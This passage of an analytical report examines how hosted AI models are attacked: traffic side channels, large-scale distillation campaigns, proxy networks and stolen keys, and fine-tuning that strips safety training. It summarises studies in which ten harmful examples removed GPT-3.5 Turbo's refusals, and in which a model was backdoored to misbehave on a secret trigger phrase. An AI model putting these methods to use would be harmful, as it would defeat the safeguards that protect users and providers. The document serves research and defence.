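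Providers can fix this by giving each customer or organisation a separate cache, and several stopped using shared caches after Gu and colleagues informed them of the problem. Separate caches save less work, because the server has to process the same prompt opening once for every customer. Separation matters more when prompts stay cached for longer. In October 2026, OpenAI began offering to keep cached prompts for 12 hours, which would give an attacker that long to test guesses if the cache were shared.

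### The size and timing of encrypted traffic

Someone on the network between the customer and the provider, such as an internet service provider or the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, can measure replies without an account. Encryption hides the words, but chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and the observer can see the size and arrival time of each encrypted packet.

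In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions and sent them all to 28 models. They then recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to identify the money laundering questions. The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how many of the conversations they flag are correct matches.

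A real observer would face far more unrelated traffic. McDonald and Bar Or estimated what would happen with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For many models, they projected that a classifier could find 5–20% of the target conversations without any false alarms.

The projection goes well beyond the data. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, with one target conversation for every 10,000 unrelated ones, the classifier would raise two or three false alarms per target and would miss most of the targets. The experiment clearly shows that traffic reveals topics, but it does not show that an observer could reliably pick out rare conversations.

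Stronger encryption would not close this leak either. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Replacing that cryptography is important for other reasons, but observers could still see the sizes and arrival times of packets.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding to each packet, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to the pieces they send. Padding uses more bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes the answer appear in bursts. A customer can also ask for the whole reply at once, which removes the token-by-token pattern but still reveals roughly how long the answer is and how long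 it took to produce.

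## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A competitor can also distil someone else's model by sending questions to its API and training on the replies. This does not require the teacher's weights, so the copying assumption can fail even if the custody assumption holds.

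In the most common form, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token. Training minimises the total surprisal the student assigns to those answers, the same kind of objective that Si and colleagues used to teach a model its control tokens. To calculate this surprisal, an imitator needs only the text of the answers from the teacher, so a provider cannot prevent this kind of copying by hiding token probabilities.

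### What the copy leaves out

The attacks on the final layer recovered numbers equivalent to the model's own, but a distilled student has different weights from its teacher, and often a different architecture and size. For one experiment in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues trained a small model from Meta's Llama family on answers from a Qwen model with more than four times as many weights.

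The student learns only from what the collected answers contain. If an imitator collects only programming answers, the training data include no examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon. The provider's filters and logging are separate programs, so copying the answers does not copy them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that imitators may copy a model's core abilities without the matching safety measures. An imitator can build its own safeguards, but the teacher's provider cannot control whether it does.

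The provider still handles every request and could in principle refuse the imitator's, but each one looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. An honest customer might well send that. The prompt suggests distillation only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

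### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed further campaigns to Alibaba later in the year.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Reported in | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of politically sensitive questions |
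| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June | Software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

The June figure covers about six weeks and comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. The September figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of news coverage of Anthropic's update. The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

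These counts are a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the February total, but Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to improve a model's answers, so a short reply may be more useful than a long one. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produced training examples without access to Claude's hidden reasoning.

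Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the request data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders cannot check this because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

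The September update named seven companies, including Zhipu and Xiaomi. ClawBeat reports that they had also found ways to collect Claude's answers without writing all the questions themselves. Some fed Claude conversations between their own models and users, or silently passed their customers' requests to Claude. Others bought transcripts from resellers. A company that buys transcripts may never send a request to Anthropic, so Anthropic may have no account to close. Martindale (2026) argues in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that the trade in other people's conversations is much harder to catch.

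The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

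### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek had faced similar accusations in early 2025, after it released its reasoning model R1. Gibney (2025) reported in *Nature* that DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which would contain AI-written text. Javaheri and colleagues describe the accusations as rebutted and then revived. The denial concerned OpenAI's models and came before Anthropic published its figures, so it does not address the later claims about Claude.

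Martindale reports that China responded to the 2026 accusations by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips, according to SCSP.

Even if every count is right, distillation may not explain most of the Chinese companies' progress. When Anthropic made its first accusations, the newsletter Interconnects called the size of the benefit the core question. EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work. But a company can collect a huge amount of data and still get most of its model's ability from its own engineering.

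Some details in the advisory also need careful reading. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions, but not for the R1 that caused the original dispute. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could distill without an API or a false account because OpenAI published the weights for anyone to download.

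Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models do not show how much distillation helped. SCSP cites a chart by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. By SCSP's reading, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns were under way while the lead was growing. The lead might have grown faster without distillation, or the campaigns might have mattered less than the agencies think. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores alone cannot separate these from the effects of copying.

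Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on AI chips, which its argument helps to justify. Its claim is still plausible, because distillation works in controlled tests. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, makes the more modest claim that distillation helps China's AI companies remain "an even faster follower". This claim fits distillation better, because a student model needs a teacher model that already has the ability.

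### What hidden reasoning is worth to an imitator

Providers hide a model's reasoning partly to make distillation less useful. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting exact reasoning as a matter of safety in cybersecurity. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that student models given exact reasoning did better than those given summaries in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security work.

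Summaries therefore make copying less effective, but a student can still learn a good deal from them. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) report students' scores before and after training. They trained each student on a record of the teacher's actions in long tasks, with the space for its reasoning left empty, and added a second training term that kept the student close to its original behaviour. In some tests they also included short summaries of the teacher's reasoning.

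| Teacher | Student | Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | Actions only | AppWorld | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-32B | Actions only | AppWorld | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | Actions and summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs and summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs and summaries | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 28% |

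The students saw no full reasoning in training, but they could still reason when Kopiczko and colleagues turned reasoning on afterwards. They reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. The last two rows matter most for API-only access because GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model and the students learned only from what its API returns to a customer. The student still failed most of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, but it had only about 4 billion weights and solved 3% before training.

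Adding summaries raised the score gain of the smaller student taught by Qwen3.6-27B from 11 points to 28. A provider that wanted to prevent this kind of copying would have to shorten or remove the summaries too. Honest customers would then lose what they can still see of the model's reasoning. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and that it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

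### Further training after distillation

Most tests of these defences stop when the student has finished learning from the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a real competitor would then train the student further with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers to a question whose solution a computer can check, and the correct answers are made more likely.

Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation in almost all their comparisons on mathematics, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The reason lies in how often a model succeeds at least once. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

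$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A student that solves a hard problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning can build on that success, but it has nothing to reinforce if the student never finds a correct answer. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation was better than reinforcement learning at widening the range of problems a model could sometimes solve, and that reinforcement learning then turned these occasional successes into higher accuracy.

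A defence therefore has to do more than keep the student's accuracy low after distillation, because a student with poor accuracy may still succeed often enough to improve from those successes.

To test summaries, Javaheri and colleagues had a weak helper model expand each summary and final answer into a longer line of reasoning, then trained the student on the result. These reconstructions had to be as useful for training as the teacher's real reasoning, but did not have to match it. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions improved about as much as those trained on the full reasoning. The team also applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that it made the summaries these services return ineffective as a defence.

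OpenAI's result seems to conflict with this one, since its students still did better with exact reasoning after some reinforcement learning. But the experiments differ. O’Shei describes OpenAI's reinforcement learning as lightweight, and a longer run might have removed that advantage. OpenAI tested coding and security, where a single task can take many steps, while Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics. They also lacked the computing power to combine the two kinds of training for students of more than 3 billion weights. Their results are good evidence that a defence can look much stronger than it is, but weaker evidence that summaries give no protection against a large company training a large model.

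### Altered answers

A provider can also change its model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns less. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and estimates which tokens would make the small model worse at a chosen task if it were trained on them. The provider then makes the teacher model more likely to choose those tokens, while trying to keep the answers useful to readers.

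Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a student model with half a billion weights and three strengths of alteration to the teacher's answers. The alterations lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three reduced what the student learned from distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, the students taught with the two weaker alterations did almost as well as a student taught with unaltered answers, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The strongest alteration did lasting damage, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Even a 10% drop in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a commercial service.

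An imitator can also undo part of the damage by choosing which answers to learn from. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat this as a game between the two sides. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value of answer $y$ to question $x$ for training a student. The provider wants to release less valuable answers without moving too far from its original model, and the student wants to concentrate on the valuable ones without going too far beyond what the provider released. For a given $v$, the best choices are

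$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{eff}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the original model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ those of the released version, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ the weight each answer has in the student's training. $\lambda$ measures how strongly the provider reacts, and $\eta$ how strongly the student reacts.

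Suppose a model gives an instructive answer, with a value of 1, half the time and an uninformative one, with a value of 0, the other half. If the provider sets $\lambda = \ln 4$, the share of instructive answers falls to 20%. If the student then sets $\eta = \ln 4$, each instructive answer counts four times as much as an uninformative one, which restores the even mixture. This works because the two exponents cancel when the first formula is substituted into the second and $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are equal. In practice, the student still has fewer different instructive answers to learn from, and it may misjudge their value.

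Allouah and colleagues tested such students on two sets of mathematics problems. Against the strongest existing defences, a student that weighted the answers by value was about 50% more accurate than one that weighted them equally. For example, if a defence seemed to limit a student to 30% accuracy, a student that weighted by value would reach about 45%. The team calls its estimate of the leak a lower bound because its student only reweighted answers it already had, whereas a real imitator could also ask new questions.

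Allouah and colleagues' own defence combines the teacher's predictions with those of a small stand-in student. It steers the teacher away from wording it finds much more likely than the small model does, since a student would probably learn the most from such wording. On one set of problems, answers took about 1.6 times as long to produce with this defence, compared with 2.9 times for the best existing method. Against a student that weighted its data, the faster defence performed much closer to the slower one than earlier tests suggested. The team concludes that no defence is best on protection, computation and quality together, and that strong distillation remains hard to stop.

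According to Allouah and colleagues, Libon and colleagues (2026) used antidistillation sampling to show that whether a defence is judged effective can depend on how many questions an imitator may ask, how much data it can gather and what the interface returns. A provider that reports a defence as effective should therefore specify the kind of imitator it is effective against.

Other researchers have tried changing the style of the teacher's reasoning instead. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested whether an imitator could clean up the altered text with DIPPER, a program that replaces words and reorders sentences. The cleanup failed, and the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed low. But DIPPER is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. An imitator could have a general language model rewrite every answer in an ordinary style, a stronger attack that the paper also simulates.

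In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering answers only for customers a provider suspects of distillation. Most customers would then keep the normal service, so the provider could alter the suspects' answers more heavily. However, an honest customer suspected by mistake would pay for worse answers and might never find out. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A company that noticed them could discard the altered answers and switch to other accounts.

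### Finding the imitator

Javaheri and colleagues suggest looking at requests in batches, since a single answer has to stay useful to honest customers. Anthropic already looks for repeated prompts, coordinated accounts and heavy use aimed at a few abilities. It also runs classifiers to detect extraction attempts and shares signs of suspicious activity with other companies and the authorities.

Counting requests per account would not be enough to detect copying. SCSP's figures for Alibaba are 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about 45 days, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily send that many. Batch detection therefore depends on linking the false accounts behind a campaign, which is difficult because they are set up to look unrelated.

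In October, Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its newer defences had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". The reduction fits with the repairs to encrypted reasoning, though Anthropic describes the evidence as early.

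The estimate measures how much reasoning imitators obtained, not how much their models improved. It can cover only the campaigns that Anthropic noticed, so imitators who learned to hide better would make the defences look more effective. It also leaves out what imitators had already collected and what they learn from visible answers and summaries. What imitators still obtain could be useful. Cutting a campaign of 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99% would leave 1.5 million to 15 million, and MiniMax's whole campaign in the February report came to about 13 million.

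OpenAI has published a similar measure. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. OpenAI also checks the instructions its models send to outside tools, because a model could reveal its reasoning to the customer by copying it into them. These results show that a model's exact reasoning has become much harder to get, but Kopiczko and colleagues' student models did not need it.

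### Harmful abilities from harmless answers

Providers often defend these measures by warning of the harm a distilled model might do without safeguards. Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, which it accuses of distilling the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models. A provider's filters might limit this danger, since an imitator cannot train on dangerous answers that the filters have blocked.

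Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) found that blocking harmful answers is not enough, because a model can become better at harmful tasks when someone trains it on a well-guarded model's harmless answers. Much of the knowledge and skill needed for a dangerous task is also used in ordinary ones, and the model being trained may already have some of the rest.

A classifier like Anthropic's checks each exchange separately for whether it would help someone do harm. In this case it could correctly allow every exchange, and the collection would still make another model more dangerous. Stricter rules would block ordinary chemistry or programming questions from many people with good reasons to ask them. The provider could look for customers who collect unusual numbers of answers in a sensitive field, but it would need to know which accounts belong together. Once the imitator has the answers, it trains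 its model on its own machines, where the provider cannot filter or log anything.

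## Fine-tuning offered through an API

A customer of a fine-tuning service has the provider train a copy of the provider's model, whereas a company that copies a model's answers has to train a model of its own. The fine-tuned copy stays on the provider's servers, so the custody assumption holds. The alteration assumption fails, because the customer is paying to change how the model behaves.

### Who controls what

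In OpenAI's 2023 fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, each training example contained a system prompt, a user's message and the answer the customer wanted. The customer wrote all three, and training made the wanted answers more likely, using the same kind of objective that Si and colleagues used for their control tokens. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers could otherwise set only the number of passes through the data. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which customers can also train a tuned model further, so a provider that tests tuned models has to test them again after each round.

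| Stage | The customer decides | The provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The examples and the number of passes | Whether to accept the examples |
| During training | Nothing | The method, and whether to add examples of its own |
| After training | Nothing | Whether the tuned model may be used |
| In use | The prompts | Filters, logs, quotas and withdrawal |

Before fine-tuning a model, Microsoft rates the customer's training examples in the same four categories as its input filter, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft tests the new model and refuses to deploy it if too many answers are harmful. It tells the customer which categories caused the failure, which helps honest customers correct their data but also reveals to dishonest ones something about what the checks detect.

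The mediation assumption still holds once the tuned model is in use, so the provider can filter its answers, keep logs and switch it off. None of these controls apply to someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights. Some filters may need adjusting, however. For example, Anthropic's linear probe reads a model's activations, which fine-tuning changes, so a probe trained on the original model may not work as well on a customer's version.

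### Ten examples for under 20 cents

Qi and colleagues tested whether a model's safety training would survive fine-tuning. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. They used GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, then calculated the share rated 5.

They then trained two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on small sets of openly harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They could reach GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's API, while anyone could download the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat.

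| Harmful training examples | Harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the number of harmful answers from 6 to 293 out of 330. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, rather than just memorising ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model.

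The hosted model did no better than the downloadable one. Keeping its weights on a server gave no protection here because OpenAI ran the training for the customer.

The tuned models also kept their ordinary abilities, so they could still write competent answers. GPT-4 rated those answers as breaking the rules, but its ratings don't measure how much damage they could have done. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that judging the practical danger would take experts in each field. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far less capable than the models of 2026, and the same loss of safety would matter more in a model that knows more.

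### Losing safety by accident

Qi and colleagues also trained the models on three datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images.

| Training data | Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
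| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt. The safety losses are much smaller than with harmful examples, but these customers would not have intended any. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be as helpful as possible may weaken its tendency to refuse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

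A provider can limit such accidents by controlling the training settings. Llama-2-7b-Chat generally lost more safety when fine-tuning departed from the recommended settings. OpenAI's customers could change only the number of passes over the training data, and extra passes did not necessarily make the model more harmful.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren. The company might rely on the original model's safety and never notice that its own version was less safe. If a pupil came to harm, it would be unclear who was liable, because the developer could argue that the customer's training had broken the causal link between its model and the harm. Rules that require a developer to test a model before release have a similar gap, since the tests don't cover the versions customers make from it.

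### Screening the data and adding to it

OpenAI screened training data in 2023, but its system flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the same examples, it gave all 100 the highest score for harm. Better screening could therefore have stopped the crudest version of this attack. Screening also requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which may include private records or trade secrets. Screening for harmful content would not have prevented the loss of safety caused by fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly.

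Later research found the same problem in newer models. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported it in GPT-4. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* and showed that screening training examples or answers one at a time is not enough to prevent misuse. They measured this with multiple-choice questions and did not consider their attack the most practical one available. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, so the result is only indirect evidence about the models customers can tune today. But the weakness comes from screening items one at a time, so replacing the model would not by itself remove it.

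Providers could instead look for patterns across many examples, as they do to detect distillation. Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult because training sets can be very large and customers also send many unrelated, harmless requests.

The provider can also add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to whatever the customer uploads. This defence does not depend on recognising bad data. Qi and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

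| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 10 | 72.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 23.0% |
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 250 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca | 500 | 19.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 22.1% |

The added safety examples helped in every case but never fully restored the model's original safety. With as many safety examples as harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave 76 harmful answers, compared with 6 before any fine-tuning. With Alpaca, most of the benefit came from the first 250 safety examples. The rise of eight harmful answers between 500 and 1,000 examples is probably noise. Qi and colleagues did not fully measure how much the added examples reduced the model's usefulness. A customer whose model has to discuss crime or medicine might find that it refuses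 too often.

### Testing the tuned model

Unlike screening the data, testing the finished model measures the behaviour that the provider cares about, so it can catch accidental damage whatever the cause. For example, the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test requests, which would be easy to spot.

A dishonest customer is harder to catch because they can train a backdoor into the model. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that behaved badly mainly when the prompt contained a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, without the phrase, it gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time, not far above the original model's 1.8%. With the phrase, the rate was 63.3%. A good test result is therefore much weaker evidence that a model is safe if the customer may be dishonest.

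The provider has another chance to notice a backdoor when the customer uses it. The secret phrase and the harmful answer both pass through the provider's servers, where an output filter can check the answer even if the provider doesn't know the phrase. A fine-tuning service is therefore still safer than giving the customer the weights. However, Davies and colleagues' result also applies to filters that judge each answer separately.

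### Choosing the customers and the models

Shevlane proposed that developers vet each modification. A provider can also vet the customers who request modifications. In May 2026, Microsoft made reinforcement learning fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, but only to customers it had approved (Microsoft, 2026). Approval gives the provider a known organisation to hold responsible and reduces the number of tuned models it has to monitor. But it doesn't prevent accidental damage, because an approved hospital or bank can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training as easily as any other customer.

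The provider can also allow fine-tuning only on its less capable models. Even if a customer removes all of such a model's refusals, its knowledge and skill still limit the harm it can do. Fine-tuning can add some skill, but a smaller or older model usually needs to gain more before it becomes dangerous. This defence works against both careless and dishonest customers, and it doesn't require the provider to detect anything. However, it forces honest customers to choose between a model adapted to their work and the best one available.

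### What providers still offer

By late 2026 the main services had largely adopted this last arrangement. None of the services below lists fine-tuning for the newest and strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

| Service | Models customers can fine-tune | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly GPT-4.1 models | Existing active customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Existing customers |
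| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement learning | Approved customers |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.8 Flash | Customers generally |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, several Amazon Nova and Llama models | Customers generally |

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced general availability of fine-tuning for three Gemini 3 models on October 19 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. The notes up to November 23 announce no fine-tuning for any Gemini 4 model, although Google had released its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 and Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10.

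Anthropic has offered much less. Its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) introduced fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service for what was then Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model. In July 2026, when Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

OpenAI is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform", according to a company notice quoted in a customer's post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. OpenAI's timeline says that organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

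Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the last days allowed can use the result for little more than a week.

OpenAI gives no reason for the withdrawal in its timeline. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, and the customer who posted the notice wondered whether the company wanted to save money. Safety may have played a part, but OpenAI cut off customers based on how recently they had used the service rather than what they did with it, which doesn't suggest an urgent safety problem.

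Microsoft's plans are also evidence against an urgent safety problem with these models. Microsoft will let existing customers fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the tuned models until October. Demand had not disappeared either. Hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

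## False accounts, stolen keys and stolen weights

Approving customers before they fine-tune a model helps only if the provider knows who they are. Like other computer systems, an API checks accounts and keys rather than the people using them. The model's weights are files on machines that employees and contractors have to run and repair. The provider can therefore misidentify its customers or lose control of the weights even when the model works as intended.

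### Why a ban does not exclude a person

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The companies it accused of distillation in February 2026 got access anyway, through commercial proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

The network also mixed requests from Chinese developers with those of unrelated customers. This made the developers harder to detect, and it means banning an account can cut off people who were using it for ordinary work.

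The same model is often sold through several channels. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies accessed models through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies that host the models, and aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one interface. The aggregators automatically obscured data about who was sending the requests. The companies also used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and when a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

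The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The provider may know who pays for such an account without knowing who is using it.

The agencies advise providers to compare each account's use with normal use for its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. These checks are easy to run, but a programmer who leaves several AI agents running overnight may look much like a team sharing a password.

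The agencies also want developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare their records, because each sees only part of a campaign. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, which Anthropic could see only by comparing accounts. Comparing records across companies would reveal more, but they would have to share data about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

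### Keys in the wrong hands

A thief with a stolen API key doesn't need a false account. The server accepts the key, bills its owner and records the thief's requests under the owner's name.

Developers often expose keys by accident. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three sites where people publish models and programs that use them. These sites tell developers to store passwords and keys on a settings page instead of writing them into the program. But a running program may print a key to its log, and some sites let anyone read the logs.

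The team's software flagged 936 applications, about one in a thousand, that appeared to leak credentials this way even though they had followed the official advice. The team checked a sample by hand and confirmed many real leaks, but did not confirm all 936. The credentials also included database passwords and keys to other services, so the figure is not a count of stolen access to language models. The leaks show that a careful developer can still lose a key because of someone else's design decision.

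Withdrawing access can also fail. On Hugging Face, the team found that some login tokens for an application kept working after the application changed owner. It also found 139,475 applications, about 14% of the total, that used outdated software with known flaws that could let an attacker run code inside them. Such an attacker may be able to read an application's keys even if its log is private.

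### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, so that they could fix their software before models with similar hacking skills became common. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

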